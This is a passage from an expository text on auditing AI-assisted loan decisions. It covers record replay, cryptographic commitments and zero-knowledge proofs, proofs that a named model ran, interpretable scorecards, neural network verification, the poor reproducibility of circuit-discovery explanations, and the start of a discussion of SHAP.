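If the lender can't rerun the model reliably, it can at least store what the model produced. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, a tool that sits between an agent and everything outside it, including the language model. It saves each request and response. During a replay, it cuts the network connection and answers every request with the saved responses. In 250 replays of five workloads, the result always matched the original.

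The perfect score reflects only the recording, because the language model took no part in the replays. Replay is still valuable. The auditor can check that the lender's software calculated 43% from €3,000 and €1,290 and proposed a refusal. She can also correct the stored income to €3,300 and run the software again to see whether it approves the loan. Neither step requires the old model, the provider's cooperation or a GPU.

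A replay can't reveal what the record omits. In another part of *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs in which two small models reconciled figures, and deleted either the first tool call or all of them. Because he made the same deletion in every record, the records still agreed perfectly with one another, and they all passed a format check. A check for the tools each task required detected the deletions in 24 runs. Only a comparison with a second log, which a different part of the software had written as each call finished, detected them in all 48.

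The lender could apply the same idea by having its document store keep its own log of the files the model opened. If the case record lists one payslip and the document store lists two, the auditor knows to investigate the discrepancy. However, the lender controls both logs, so this doesn't protect against a lender that falsifies both.

### Committing to a rule before the decision

Cryptography can remove some of the need to trust the lender, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article that predates today's language models. They observe that publishing a program's source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Someone who reads the code still doesn't know whether that code produced the decision about her, and an organisation may have good reasons to keep it secret, such as to prevent gaming.

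They propose that an organisation instead prove procedural regularity, which means that it fixed its procedure in advance, applied the same one to everybody, and didn't design it to disadvantage a particular person. The proof relies on two cryptographic tools.

A commitment lets the lender fix its rule in advance and keep it secret until an audit. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The lender takes the file with its 40% rule, adds a long random number, computes the hash and publishes only the hash before anyone applies. The random number stops outsiders from discovering the rule by hashing "40%", "41%" and so on until they find a match. Later, the lender shows the rule and the random number to an auditor, who recomputes the hash. If the strings match, the lender hasn't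 changed the rule.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her colour-blind friend Ben, and she wants to convince him that they differ. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them to Anna and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, Anna could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red. Proofs about software also use challenges that a cheat would almost certainly fail. The prover turns the program into a large set of equations and shows that it has numbers that satisfy all of them, without revealing the numbers.

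In the loan example, the lender would first publish a commitment to its rule, and then a commitment to each applicant's figures. After each decision, it would publish a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed figures, gives the announced result. The refused applicant could ask the lender to open the commitment to her figures, and would find €3,000 and €1,290. Everyone would check their proof against the same commitment to the rule, so the lender couldn't have used a special rule for her. Even if the limit were a trade secret, she could check her proof without learning it.

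Kroll and colleagues also deal with random choices, which matters for language models. A lender that can choose the random seed could rerun the model until it got the answer it wanted and record only that run. It can rule this out by committing to the seeds in advance, or by combining its own number with one it can't control.

The scheme is practical for something as simple as the ratio check, but it doesn't prove how the €3,000 got into the committed figures. The lender would need a proof that covers the language model to show that.

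### Proving that a named model ran

The lender can commit to billions of weights as easily as to a one-line rule, because a hash function accepts a file of any size. If the lender rents the model, the provider has to make the commitment. The commitment shows later that the weights haven't changed, but not that anyone used them to read these payslips.

Zero-knowledge proofs can establish that too, but they are slow to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof was under 200 kilobytes. A lender could wait that long for the occasional disputed decision, but hardly for every payslip, and an answer that the model writes token by token can involve many passes. These figures are two years old, and many models that lenders might rent today are much larger. Such systems also usually replace the model's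 ordinary arithmetic with calculations on whole numbers, so the lender has to make sure the calculation it proves gives the same answer as the one it used.

Trusted hardware requires far less computation. Some processors have a protected mode in which the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a secret key from the manufacturer. An auditor who checks the signature can see which software ran and, if that software also hashes the weights, which model. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* that Nvidia's version slowed most language model requests by less than 7%, and larger models by almost nothing. But the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and rely on the key staying secret. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract such keys from Intel and AMD processors with a cheap device attached to the computer's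 memory. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which a lender has if it runs its own servers.

Statistical checks avoid special hardware. The provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's activations as it produces the answer. A checker with the same weights then processes the prompt and answer together and compares the activations. This is much faster than producing the answer again one token at a time. The checker accepts differences below a threshold, to allow for rounding, and flags larger ones. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) used 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests. The checker needs the weights, so the applicant can't run the check herself. A small enough change to the model might also stay below the threshold.

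If the serving software is fully repeatable, the checker needs no threshold. Xin and colleagues point out that anyone with the same set-up can then rerun the request and compare the output bit for bit. A different model could still give the same short answer, such as "€3,000", so the comparison is much more informative if the lender has also stored the exact token scores, which are very unlikely to match between two different models.

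Fingerprints use a model's internals as evidence without anyone having to understand them. The checker only tests whether two sets of numbers are close enough. The result is strong evidence of which model ran, but it can't explain why the model read the payslips as it did.

### Are people any more repeatable?

A loan officer can't repeat a decision exactly. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases. The median difference between two underwriters was 55%. The law doesn't make lenders prove that an officer would decide the same way twice, so somebody might object that it is unfair to demand repeatability from a model.

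The objection is a good answer to anyone who claims that a decision is unlawful merely because the model might have decided otherwise on another day. It is a weaker reason for a lender not to make its model's decisions repeatable. Software settings can make a model consistent, which they can't do for a loan officer, and the overhead of repeatable serving has fallen considerably. An applicant would also have a fair complaint if her loan depended on how many other people were using the server at the time.

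Repeatability also allows a test that doesn't work well on people. The model may have treated the two versions of Li Wei's loan application differently by chance. A fully repeatable system would rule that out, because only the input had changed. An auditor could then give the lender's model the same payslips under a different name and attribute any change in the extracted income to the altered text. She would still need many such pairs to show that the model treats one group of names worse than another, because almost any edit might change its output when it is close to a tie.

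The same test can expose a decision that is repeatable but unlawful. A model might understate the income of applicants with foreign names by the same amount on every run. Re-execution would confirm each figure, record replay would reproduce each refusal, and a proof of inference would correctly identify the model.

The rule itself can also be at fault. Suppose an American lender ignores income from part-time jobs. An applicant earns $3,000 a month from her main job and $300 from a part-time one, and pays $1,290 a month towards her debts. The lender's software calculates a debt-to-income ratio of 43% and refuses her. Her full income would have given 39%. The lender could commit to this rule in advance and prove that it applied the rule identically to everyone. But Regulation B forbids lenders to exclude income because it comes from part-time work, so the proof would show that every such refusal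 broke the law in the same way.

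## Models simple enough for their internals to be checked

An auditor can use a proof of inference to check which model ran, but not whether the model's rule was acceptable. If the model is small enough, she can read the rule herself. The standard example in consumer lending is the credit scorecard, which adds or deducts points for facts about an applicant and compares the total with a cutoff. Lenders usually derive the points by logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates from past loans how much each fact changes the odds of default. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), this method became the industry standard by the 1990s and nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending. That claim may be too strong, since the 13 banks that Singh and colleagues met mostly score applicants with tree-based models.

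### A scorecard for the refused applicant

Suppose the lender replaces its 40% limit with the scorecard below. Everyone starts with 600 points and needs 560 for a loan.

| Factor | Band | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 20% or less | 0 |
| | Above 20%, up to 30% | −10 |
| | Above 30%, up to 40% | −20 |
| | Above 40%, up to 50% | −45 |
| | Above 50% | −70 |
| Missed payments in the past two years | None | 0 |
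| | One | −15 |
| | Two or more | −30 |
| Time in current job | Less than one year | 0 |
| | One to five years | +5 |
| | More than five years | +15 |

The applicant has a recorded ratio of 43%, two missed payments and six years in her job. Her score is 600 − 45 − 30 + 15 = 540, which is 20 points too low for the loan. If the model had processed her second payslip, her ratio would have been 39% and her score 565, which is high enough.

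The lender can take its reasons for the refusal from the same sum. The applicant's debt ratio and missed payments took points off her score, while her time in the job added some. The lender can tell what moved the score because the software calculated it by adding up these points.

Deciding which reason matters most is less simple. The lender could start everyone at 555 and add 45 points to each of the five debt rows. All the totals would stay the same, but her debt ratio would now show 0 points, and the missed payments would seem to be the only thing that counted against her. The points therefore have to be compared with what other applicants got. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the American commentary on the duty to give reasons, describes two ways to do this. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of those who only just passed, or below the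 average of all applicants. With invented averages, the two methods give different answers:

| | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her points | −45 | −30 | +15 |
| Average of those who only just passed | −35 | −12 | +9 |
| Her difference from them | −10 | −18 | +6 |
| Average of all applicants | −15 | −6 | +8 |
| Her difference from them | −30 | −24 | +7 |

Missed payments come first in one comparison and the debt ratio in the other. Both methods are acceptable under the commentary, as is any other that produces substantially similar results. The difference in order hardly matters here, because both reasons would fit in the letter. But a scorecard can have many more factors, and according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so the choice of baseline could determine which reasons she sees.

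### One check that covers every applicant

The auditor may also want to know whether a higher debt ratio could ever raise someone's score. If two applicants differ only in their debt ratio, their scores differ only by the points in their debt rows. From the lowest ratio to the highest, those rows give 0, −10, −20, −45 and −70 points. Four comparisons of neighbouring rows therefore prove that a higher ratio alone never raises any applicant's score.

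The proof is just as short for a larger scorecard. Twenty factors of five bands each produce about 95 trillion kinds of applicant, far too many to test, but the auditor still needs only those four comparisons.

This works because the scorecard is additive, meaning each factor contributes separately to the total. Statisticians have generalised the idea by replacing the bands with smooth curves, so the score is *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … , where *b* is the base, each *x* is a fact about the applicant and each *f* is a curve learned from data. An auditor can plot the curves to see how each fact affects the score. Newer versions add terms for pairs of facts, since a high debt ratio may be riskier for someone who has just started a job. In the example, a term for debt ratio and time in job would mean checking the debt rows separately for each of the three job bands, or 12 comparisons instead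 of four.

A function is monotonic if it never changes direction, and a lender can require this during training. Without this constraint, a curve might rise at very high debt ratios only because the few borrowers with those ratios happened to repay. Some additive models have the constraint built in for chosen features.

An additive model can still be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise terms in popular additive models often have such irregular contours that nobody can meaningfully check them against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each pairwise term to a single smooth hill or dip. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairwise terms and nearly as accurate as those with them.

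### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants organisations to use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, the organisation could use the simple model instead of the original. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong about one case in ten, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether her case is one of those.

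Her main example is COMPAS, the reoffending tool described earlier, which uses more than 130 factors. A learning algorithm produced a list of three rules for the same task. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar error rates. The rules also need fewer entries, so staff are less likely to make a mistake when filling in a form. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

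Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability do not necessarily conflict, at least for data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret its models, it found faults in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

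She considers two possible mandates. One would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, which is weaker, would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) also found, across 216 datasets, that methods that explicitly aim for few terms took significantly longer to train. A lender that retrains its model once or twice a year could probably accept the longer training time.

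### How much accuracy a lender would give up

The more serious reply to Rudin is that lenders do lose accuracy with interpretable models, though the evidence depends on which interpretable model they use. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The paper on hybrid credit scoring cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers in which ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 3–5 AUC points. With a 5-point gain, a lender could rank 80 of 100 such pairs correctly instead of 75. Lenders who keep a plain scorecard lose that accuracy and refuse some creditworthy applicants as a result.

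Additive models with pairwise terms do better. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested one on 300 datasets arranged in rows and columns, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods. The ranking doesn't show how far ahead the leaders were. The version without pairwise terms did worse in their trials, so the accuracy came partly from the terms that Koike finds hard to read. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy where combinations of many features matter.

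Dimitriadis and colleagues also removed whole regions from the training data of 40 datasets and tested the models on those regions. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a widely used program that builds ensembles of decision trees. This could matter to a lender that starts receiving a new kind of applicant. But the gaps were artificial, and the test compared their model only with LightGBM.

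Meanwhile, opaque models have improved. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Two recent foundation models for tables, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, performed best on average, with the largest gains on small datasets and on those with few defaults. Such a model is pretrained on vast numbers of tables, many of them synthetic. To predict the outcome for a new applicant, it takes the lender's past loans as part of its input, without being trained on them. The lender therefore cannot print the rule as a table of points, because the rule is spread across the pretrained weights and the loan records.

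Rudin is right that a trade-off isn't inevitable, but a lender can't assume there is none in its own loan data. Her weaker mandate would at least require the lender to measure the difference. If an opaque model were half a point better, the lender would find it hard to justify giving up every check that a scorecard allows.

### Proving a property of a neural network

A lender can sometimes prove that a neural network has a particular property even if nobody can interpret how it works. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the task formally. Given a network, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, a verifier tries to show that none of those inputs leads to an unsafe output.

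Here is a network small enough to verify by hand. Let *d* be the number of percentage points by which the debt ratio exceeds 40%, and *m* the number of missed payments. The network has two neurons and one output:

- first neuron: *p* = max(0, 2*d* + *m*)
- second neuron: *q* = max(0, *d* − *m*)
- output: *r* = *p* − *q*, with a refusal if *r* is above 0

For the applicant, *d* = 3 and *m* = 2, so *p* = 8, *q* = 1 and *r* = 7, and the network refuses the applicant. The lender wants to prove that the network refuses everyone with a ratio between 41% and 45% and one to three missed payments. For these people, *d* lies between 1 and 5, and *m* between 1 and 3.

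The verifier first works out a range for each neuron. Since 2*d* + *m* runs from 3 to 13, so does *p*. Since *d* − *m* runs from −2 to 4, *q* lies between 0 and 4. The output is therefore at least 3 − 4 = −1. This bound is correct but useless, because an output of −1 would mean approval. The bound is loose because *p* reaches its minimum at *d* = 1 and *q* its maximum at *d* = 5, and no applicant can have both ratios.

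The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If *d* is no greater than *m*, the second neuron gives 0, and *r* = 2*d* + *m*, which is at least 3. If *d* is greater than *m*, then *r* = (2*d* + *m*) − (*d* − *m*) = *d* + 2*m*, which is also at least 3. The output is above 0 in both cases, so the lender has its proof. The two formulas also show that *r* rises with *d* throughout this range, which is the property the auditor checked on the scorecard.

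Each neuron that might or might not give 0 can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could need more than 10^90. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. Good verifiers tighten the bounds first and split into cases only where necessary. To handle large networks, they usually also leave some questions unanswered. This makes them incomplete, but they are still sound, meaning that they shouldn't report a false proof.

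The latest annual competition for these tools gives an idea of their range. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks with anywhere from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, including these:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | Limits on the advice over ranges of flight situations |
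| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | Monotonicity, robustness, and outputs within an expected range |
| Two small transformers that classify images | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if every pixel changes slightly |
| A large, older image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The participants vote on which sets of problems enter this track, so the 94% success rate doesn't generalize to all networks. Still, current tools seem able to verify a small credit network with a few dozen numerical inputs, and they can check monotonicity, among other properties.

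An auditor would still have to trust the verifier. One early-stage tool gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winning tool gave one. The organisers eventually want to require tools to supply proofs, which would let an auditor check a result without trusting the lender's software. Many verifiers are also designed for exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its sums. The rounding is harmless in the example, where the output stays at least 3 above the threshold, but it could matter for outputs very close to the threshold.

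### Why this does not reach models that read documents

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, while the language models that lenders rent often have billions. The one language task in the main track, safeNLP, uses a network with about 4,000 parameters. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small network then classifies. The tools verify only the small network, so the proof does not cover the language model's step.

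*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further with GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The paper checks whether the next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change very slightly. At one size of change, the check succeeded for 54% of samples. Widening a safety margin to remove false assurances lowered this to 40%. The result is not a full proof because experiments determined the margin. Changes that small also may not correspond to any different text.

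Covering all texts up to a given length is much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, a sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try every such text. Designers could instead limit how fast the model's output changes with its input, but according to the same paper, this would stop the model from making the sharp distinctions that many tasks require. The lender would also need a mathematical definition of the correct income for every possible payslip, and nobody has one.

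### A readable rule can still discriminate

The scorecard has no row for nationality, so an auditor can easily see that nationality doesn't directly add or subtract points. This is harder to establish for a large model. But the row for time in current job may act as a stand-in for nationality. Someone who moved to the country two years ago and found a job on arrival gets 5 points, and can't get the 15 given for more than five years in a job. That 10-point difference could decide a close case, and it would mainly affect recent immigrants.

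A lender can't tell from the scorecard alone how serious this is, because that depends on who applies and who repays. Rudin reports that age and criminal history correlate with race in all of her team's datasets on reoffending, so a model that uses only those two factors can still treat racial groups differently. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning readable rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias or measurement quirks and that users shouldn't treat them as causal. Baesens and colleagues cite evidence of bias in credit scorecards and say that machine-learning scoring is especially vulnerable. A readable model makes a suspicious row easier to find and remove, but the lender still needs data on groups of applicants to know which rows to suspect.

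### Letting a large model read and a small one decide

Many lenders will want a language model to read payslips, however they score applicants. They can limit it to that job and use a scorecard for the decision. Baesens and colleagues cite a similar division of labour from earlier credit research, according to which the promise of deep learning lies in using sources such as text rather than in replacing the risk model.

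Everything the auditor proved about the scorecard remains true under this design, but only for the facts the scorecard receives. If the language model extracts an income of €3,000 instead of €3,300, the scorecard can apply its rules correctly and still refuse someone who should have been approved. The lender can, however, calculate how large an error would have to be to change a decision. The applicant is 20 points short, and moving into the next debt band would give her 25, so the same €225 error that mattered under the 40% limit would also reverse this decision. Another applicant might have an extracted income of €3,000, monthly debt payments of €1,530, no missed payments and the full points for her job. Her ratio would be 51% and her score 545. An error of only €60 would be enough to reverse her decision, because an income of €3,060 would lower the ratio to 50% and raise the score to 570.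 The lender could send files to an officer whenever such a small misreading would reverse the decision.

The design works only if the language model supplies facts that someone can check against the documents. Suppose the lender adds a row that deducts 60 points when the language model rates an applicant's "financial reliability" as low. The auditor could still read every row and confirm every sum. But the language model would be making much of the decision, and the reason in the applicant's letter would be a judgement that nobody can check against a payslip.

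## Explanations from inside a large model as audit evidence

A lender can find the reasons for a refusal in a scorecard because the scorecard's total determines the decision. If a large language model proposes the refusal, there is no such total, and the lender would have to work out why from the model's weights and activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, are developing methods for this. In principle, a lender could include the resulting explanation in its Annex IV documentation or use it to answer the applicant under Article 86.

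Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, uses agreement between auditors as the test of audit evidence. Two competent auditors who examine the same system should reach compatible statements, though their wording can differ. "Her debts were too high for her income" is compatible with "her debt ratio was above the limit", but not with "the model refused her because of her job history". Passing the test doesn't make an account true, because both auditors can be wrong. But if an account fails, its content depends partly on who wrote it.

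### How circuit discovery works

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish research on why a model made one particular decision from research on how it solves a whole class of problems. Circuit discovery is mainly the second kind, so it is better suited to describing a system's general logic than to explaining a decision in a letter to one applicant.

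The layers of a transformer contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token's list of numbers separately. Each component reads from these lists, computes something and adds the result back, so later components can use it. An analyst can therefore draw the model as a network, with a connection wherever one component reads another's output. GPT-2 small, the GPT-2 model mentioned earlier, has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks and, in Mahale's way of drawing it, 32,491 connections. A circuit is a part of this network that is claimed to produce one behaviour.

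A popular test task is to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". The analyst also writes a corrupted version, for instance with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, so that the right answer becomes "John". The search then takes three runs, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, explain:

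1. The model processes the original sentence, and software saves all the activations.
2. The model processes the corrupted sentence.
3. The model processes one of the two sentences again, but software replaces one component's activation with its value from the other run.

Suppose the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" is 3 on the original sentence and −3 on the corrupted one. An attention head probably matters if inserting its original activation into the corrupted run raises the difference to 1, recovering four of the six points, but probably doesn't if the difference rises only to −2.9.

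Testing thousands of connections one by one is slow, so faster methods estimate all the effects together from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation. The analyst keeps the highest-scoring connections and checks whether they can do the task with the rest switched off. Switching off might mean setting the other activations to zero, to an average, or to their values on another sentence. All three are reasonable, but Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *CircuitKIT* that changing this choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

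### One simple task, analysed 15,840 ways

Mahale measured how much such choices affect what a provider would file. The study crossed seven of them, taking every option from published work, which gave 18,480 planned analyses of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. One of the search objectives crashed in every run, leaving 15,840. Mahale pre-registered the analyses and thresholds in a timestamped public plan before the main runs began, which made it harder to pick whichever results looked most striking.

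A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file. Each statement gave which layers contributed most (early, middle or late) and the size of the circuit (sparse, moderate or distributed).

Mahale summarises the disagreement with two numbers. Suppose ten auditors analyse the same model, and five report early layers, three late layers and two middle layers. Ten people form 45 pairs. The first group accounts for 10 pairs that agree, the second for 3 and the third for 1, so 14 pairs agree and 31 differ. The flip rate is the share of pairs that differ, here 31/45, or 69%. In general, if *n*₁ analyses give the first statement, *n*₂ the second and so on, out of *N* in total, the flip rate is

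*F* = 1 − [*n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) + *n*₂(*n*₂ − 1) + …] / [*N*(*N* − 1)].

The second number is the share of the most common statement, which is 50% in this example. Under Mahale's filing criterion, a provider may file a statement only if this share is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. At 20%, the loosest tolerance in the study, eight of the ten auditors would have to agree.

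Of the 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a circuit and therefore a statement. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common, "early layers, distributed", made up 41.1% of them, and the next, "late layers, sparse", made up 28.5%. Two analysts could easily have given a regulator contradictory accounts of where the same model does the same simple task. Mahale also wrote statements for the person affected by a decision, based on which part of the input mattered most. Even in the simplest version, which had only two possible statements, the statements differed in 39.5% of pairs.

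A regulator might hope to fix this by prescribing one of the seven choices, but none of them would be enough.

| Choice everyone makes in the same way | Pairs that still differ |
|---|---|
| How to measure a circuit's performance | 59.4% |
| How to switch off the other connections | 70.1% |
| Which objective the search uses | 70.2% |
| How demanding the threshold for a circuit is | 70.7% |
| How to corrupt the sentences | 70.9% |
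| Which version of the prompts to use | 72.3% |
| Which sample of prompts to use | 73.1% |

### How far to trust the 73%

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still differed. That figure alone wouldn't necessarily rule out filing. If 84% of auditors gave one statement and 16% gave another, about 27% of pairs would differ, but the majority's statement would pass at a tolerance of 20%.

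With the size class left in the statement, an average of 27.5% of pairs of equal-sized circuits gave different statements, but the rate varied widely by size. No pairs differed among circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections, while between 34% and 58% did at the smaller sizes. The agreement among the largest circuits is weak evidence, because a circuit with nearly a third of all the connections involves practically every component, and random selections of that size also always gave the same statement.

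At the smaller sizes, statements from random selections of equal size differed in 42.3% of pairs on average, so the discovered circuits do contain information about the model.

The study also discarded 52.3% of its analyses because no circuit met its threshold. The discard rate was below 1% for one of the four performance measures and 78% for another, so about half of the remaining statements came from a single measure. If "no circuit found" counted as a statement, it would be the most common one, with a share of 52%, but about 67% of all pairs would still differ.

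A bigger worry is that some of the circuits couldn't do the task. The smallest ones picked the right name only about 51% of the time, no better than chance, and circuits with just 10 connections supplied a third of the statements. A careful auditor might refuse to file anything based on such circuits, so the flip rate among careful auditors could be lower than 73%.

Circuits that work well can also differ from one another. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that do this task but share as few connections as possible. They found one with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, and each picked the right name every time with the rest of the model switched off. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the combined total. When the researchers removed either circuit and ran everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though most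 of the other circuit was still in place. A circuit's performance apparently depends on what else is running. Two auditors could therefore submit different circuits for the same task, and each could demonstrate that her circuit works.

Mahale's study is also a single-author preprint about one task in a model from 2019. A replication on Pythia-160m, another small model, was planned but not yet run when the preprint appeared. There is little evidence on larger models, and it isn't reassuring. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on 100 resampled sets of examples. The circuits varied more in Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, than in GPT-2 small. This result doesn't establish how much circuits would vary in the far larger models that a lender might rent.

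### Different circuits, possibly the same mechanism

The auditors' circuits could also be different descriptions of one mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" continues with "D". The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using rare tokens for some and common ones for others. The circuits differed in structure but generally also worked on tokens of other frequencies. Connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. The researchers conclude that a search probably picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that a difference in structure does not prove a difference in mechanism.

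Mahale checked whether this could explain the flip rate. Interchangeable circuits should get the same sentences right and wrong. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. It stayed below 0.05 at every size, even when the circuits were right about 95% of the time, so the bad circuits can't be the whole explanation.

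Both results may be correct, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and repeated one search method, whereas Mahale changed the method. Either way, the lender has a problem if its statement describes a circuit, because interchangeable circuits can be in different layers. An earlier study, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), found that the field's own criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, since several different circuits and interpretations met them for the same behaviour in toy models.

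### Proposals to make this evidence auditable

One response is to standardise the tools. Seth and colleagues' *CircuitKIT* puts 13 discovery methods and six checks into a common format, making it much easier to compare methods on the same task. But an auditor using a common toolkit still has to choose which result to file, and Mahale's analyses already used a single software library. If a regulator prescribed every setting, auditors would agree almost by definition, but their agreement would show only that they had followed the same instructions.

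A second response is to prove that a circuit is stable. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) rerun a search many times on random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that appear consistently. Suppose each run drops each example with a probability of 90%, and a connection appears in more than 95% of the resulting circuits. By their theorem, the connection stays in the certified circuit after any five additions, removals or replacements of examples, with high statistical confidence. On language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. However, the guarantee covers only changes to the examples, not the analyst's other settings, and in Mahale's study the choice of prompts affected the statement least.

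Mahale proposes that a provider declare all the settings a competent analyst could defend, run the analysis with each, and report how many lead to the same statement. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report how much their circuits overlap when they resample the examples, and tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Under Mahale's protocol, the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are best. But a provider could easily get 80% agreement by declaring a narrow range of similar settings, so someone independent would have to set the range or at least check it.

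In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the research community should develop audit standards together. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare. On the platform Lan and colleagues propose, researchers would post criticisms, failed replications and partial results that don't fit into papers, and experts would turn the lessons into guidelines. For example, an auditor might check whether a method also produces an explanation for a random model, or whether a result survives different kinds of corrupted prompt. Lan and colleagues warn against adopting such a system before people have tested it in practice, and against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study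 is right.

The most ambitious proposal, in *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025), is to make causal evidence from a model's internals a basis for audits, certification and insurance. Permanent logs would connect each decision to the circuits behind it. Certifiers would repeat the same interventions on each new version to see whether the circuits still behaved the same way, and an auditor could check circuits for detecting bias across groups of people. This would be valuable to a lender accused of discrimination, but it assumes auditors can agree on what the circuits are. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge doubts about this and warn of "explanation theater", persuasive stories that fail under scrutiny and give auditors false confidence. They also concede that the necessary tools and trained staff don't exist at scale.

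Other supporters of interpretability are similarly cautious. *Position* calls it "necessary but not yet sufficient" for high-stakes verification. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) says it is largely unsolved how to use these methods to show credibly that a dangerous mechanism is absent, even when the weights are public.

### Which inputs counted: SHAP and LIME

The refused applicant has the narrower question of what in her file led to the refusal. Feature attribution methods address this by giving each input a share of the result. The best known, SHAP and LIME, do not require access to the model's internals.

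SHAP compares the applicant with one or more other applicants, changes the inputs from their values to hers one at a time, and averages each input's effect over all possible orders. Suppose the result to explain is the debt ratio. The applicant's ratio is 43%, from an income of €3,000 and debt payments of €1,290. A comparison applicant with an income of €3,750 and payments of €900 has a ratio of 24%, so SHAP has to attribute the difference of 19 percentage points to income and debt payments.

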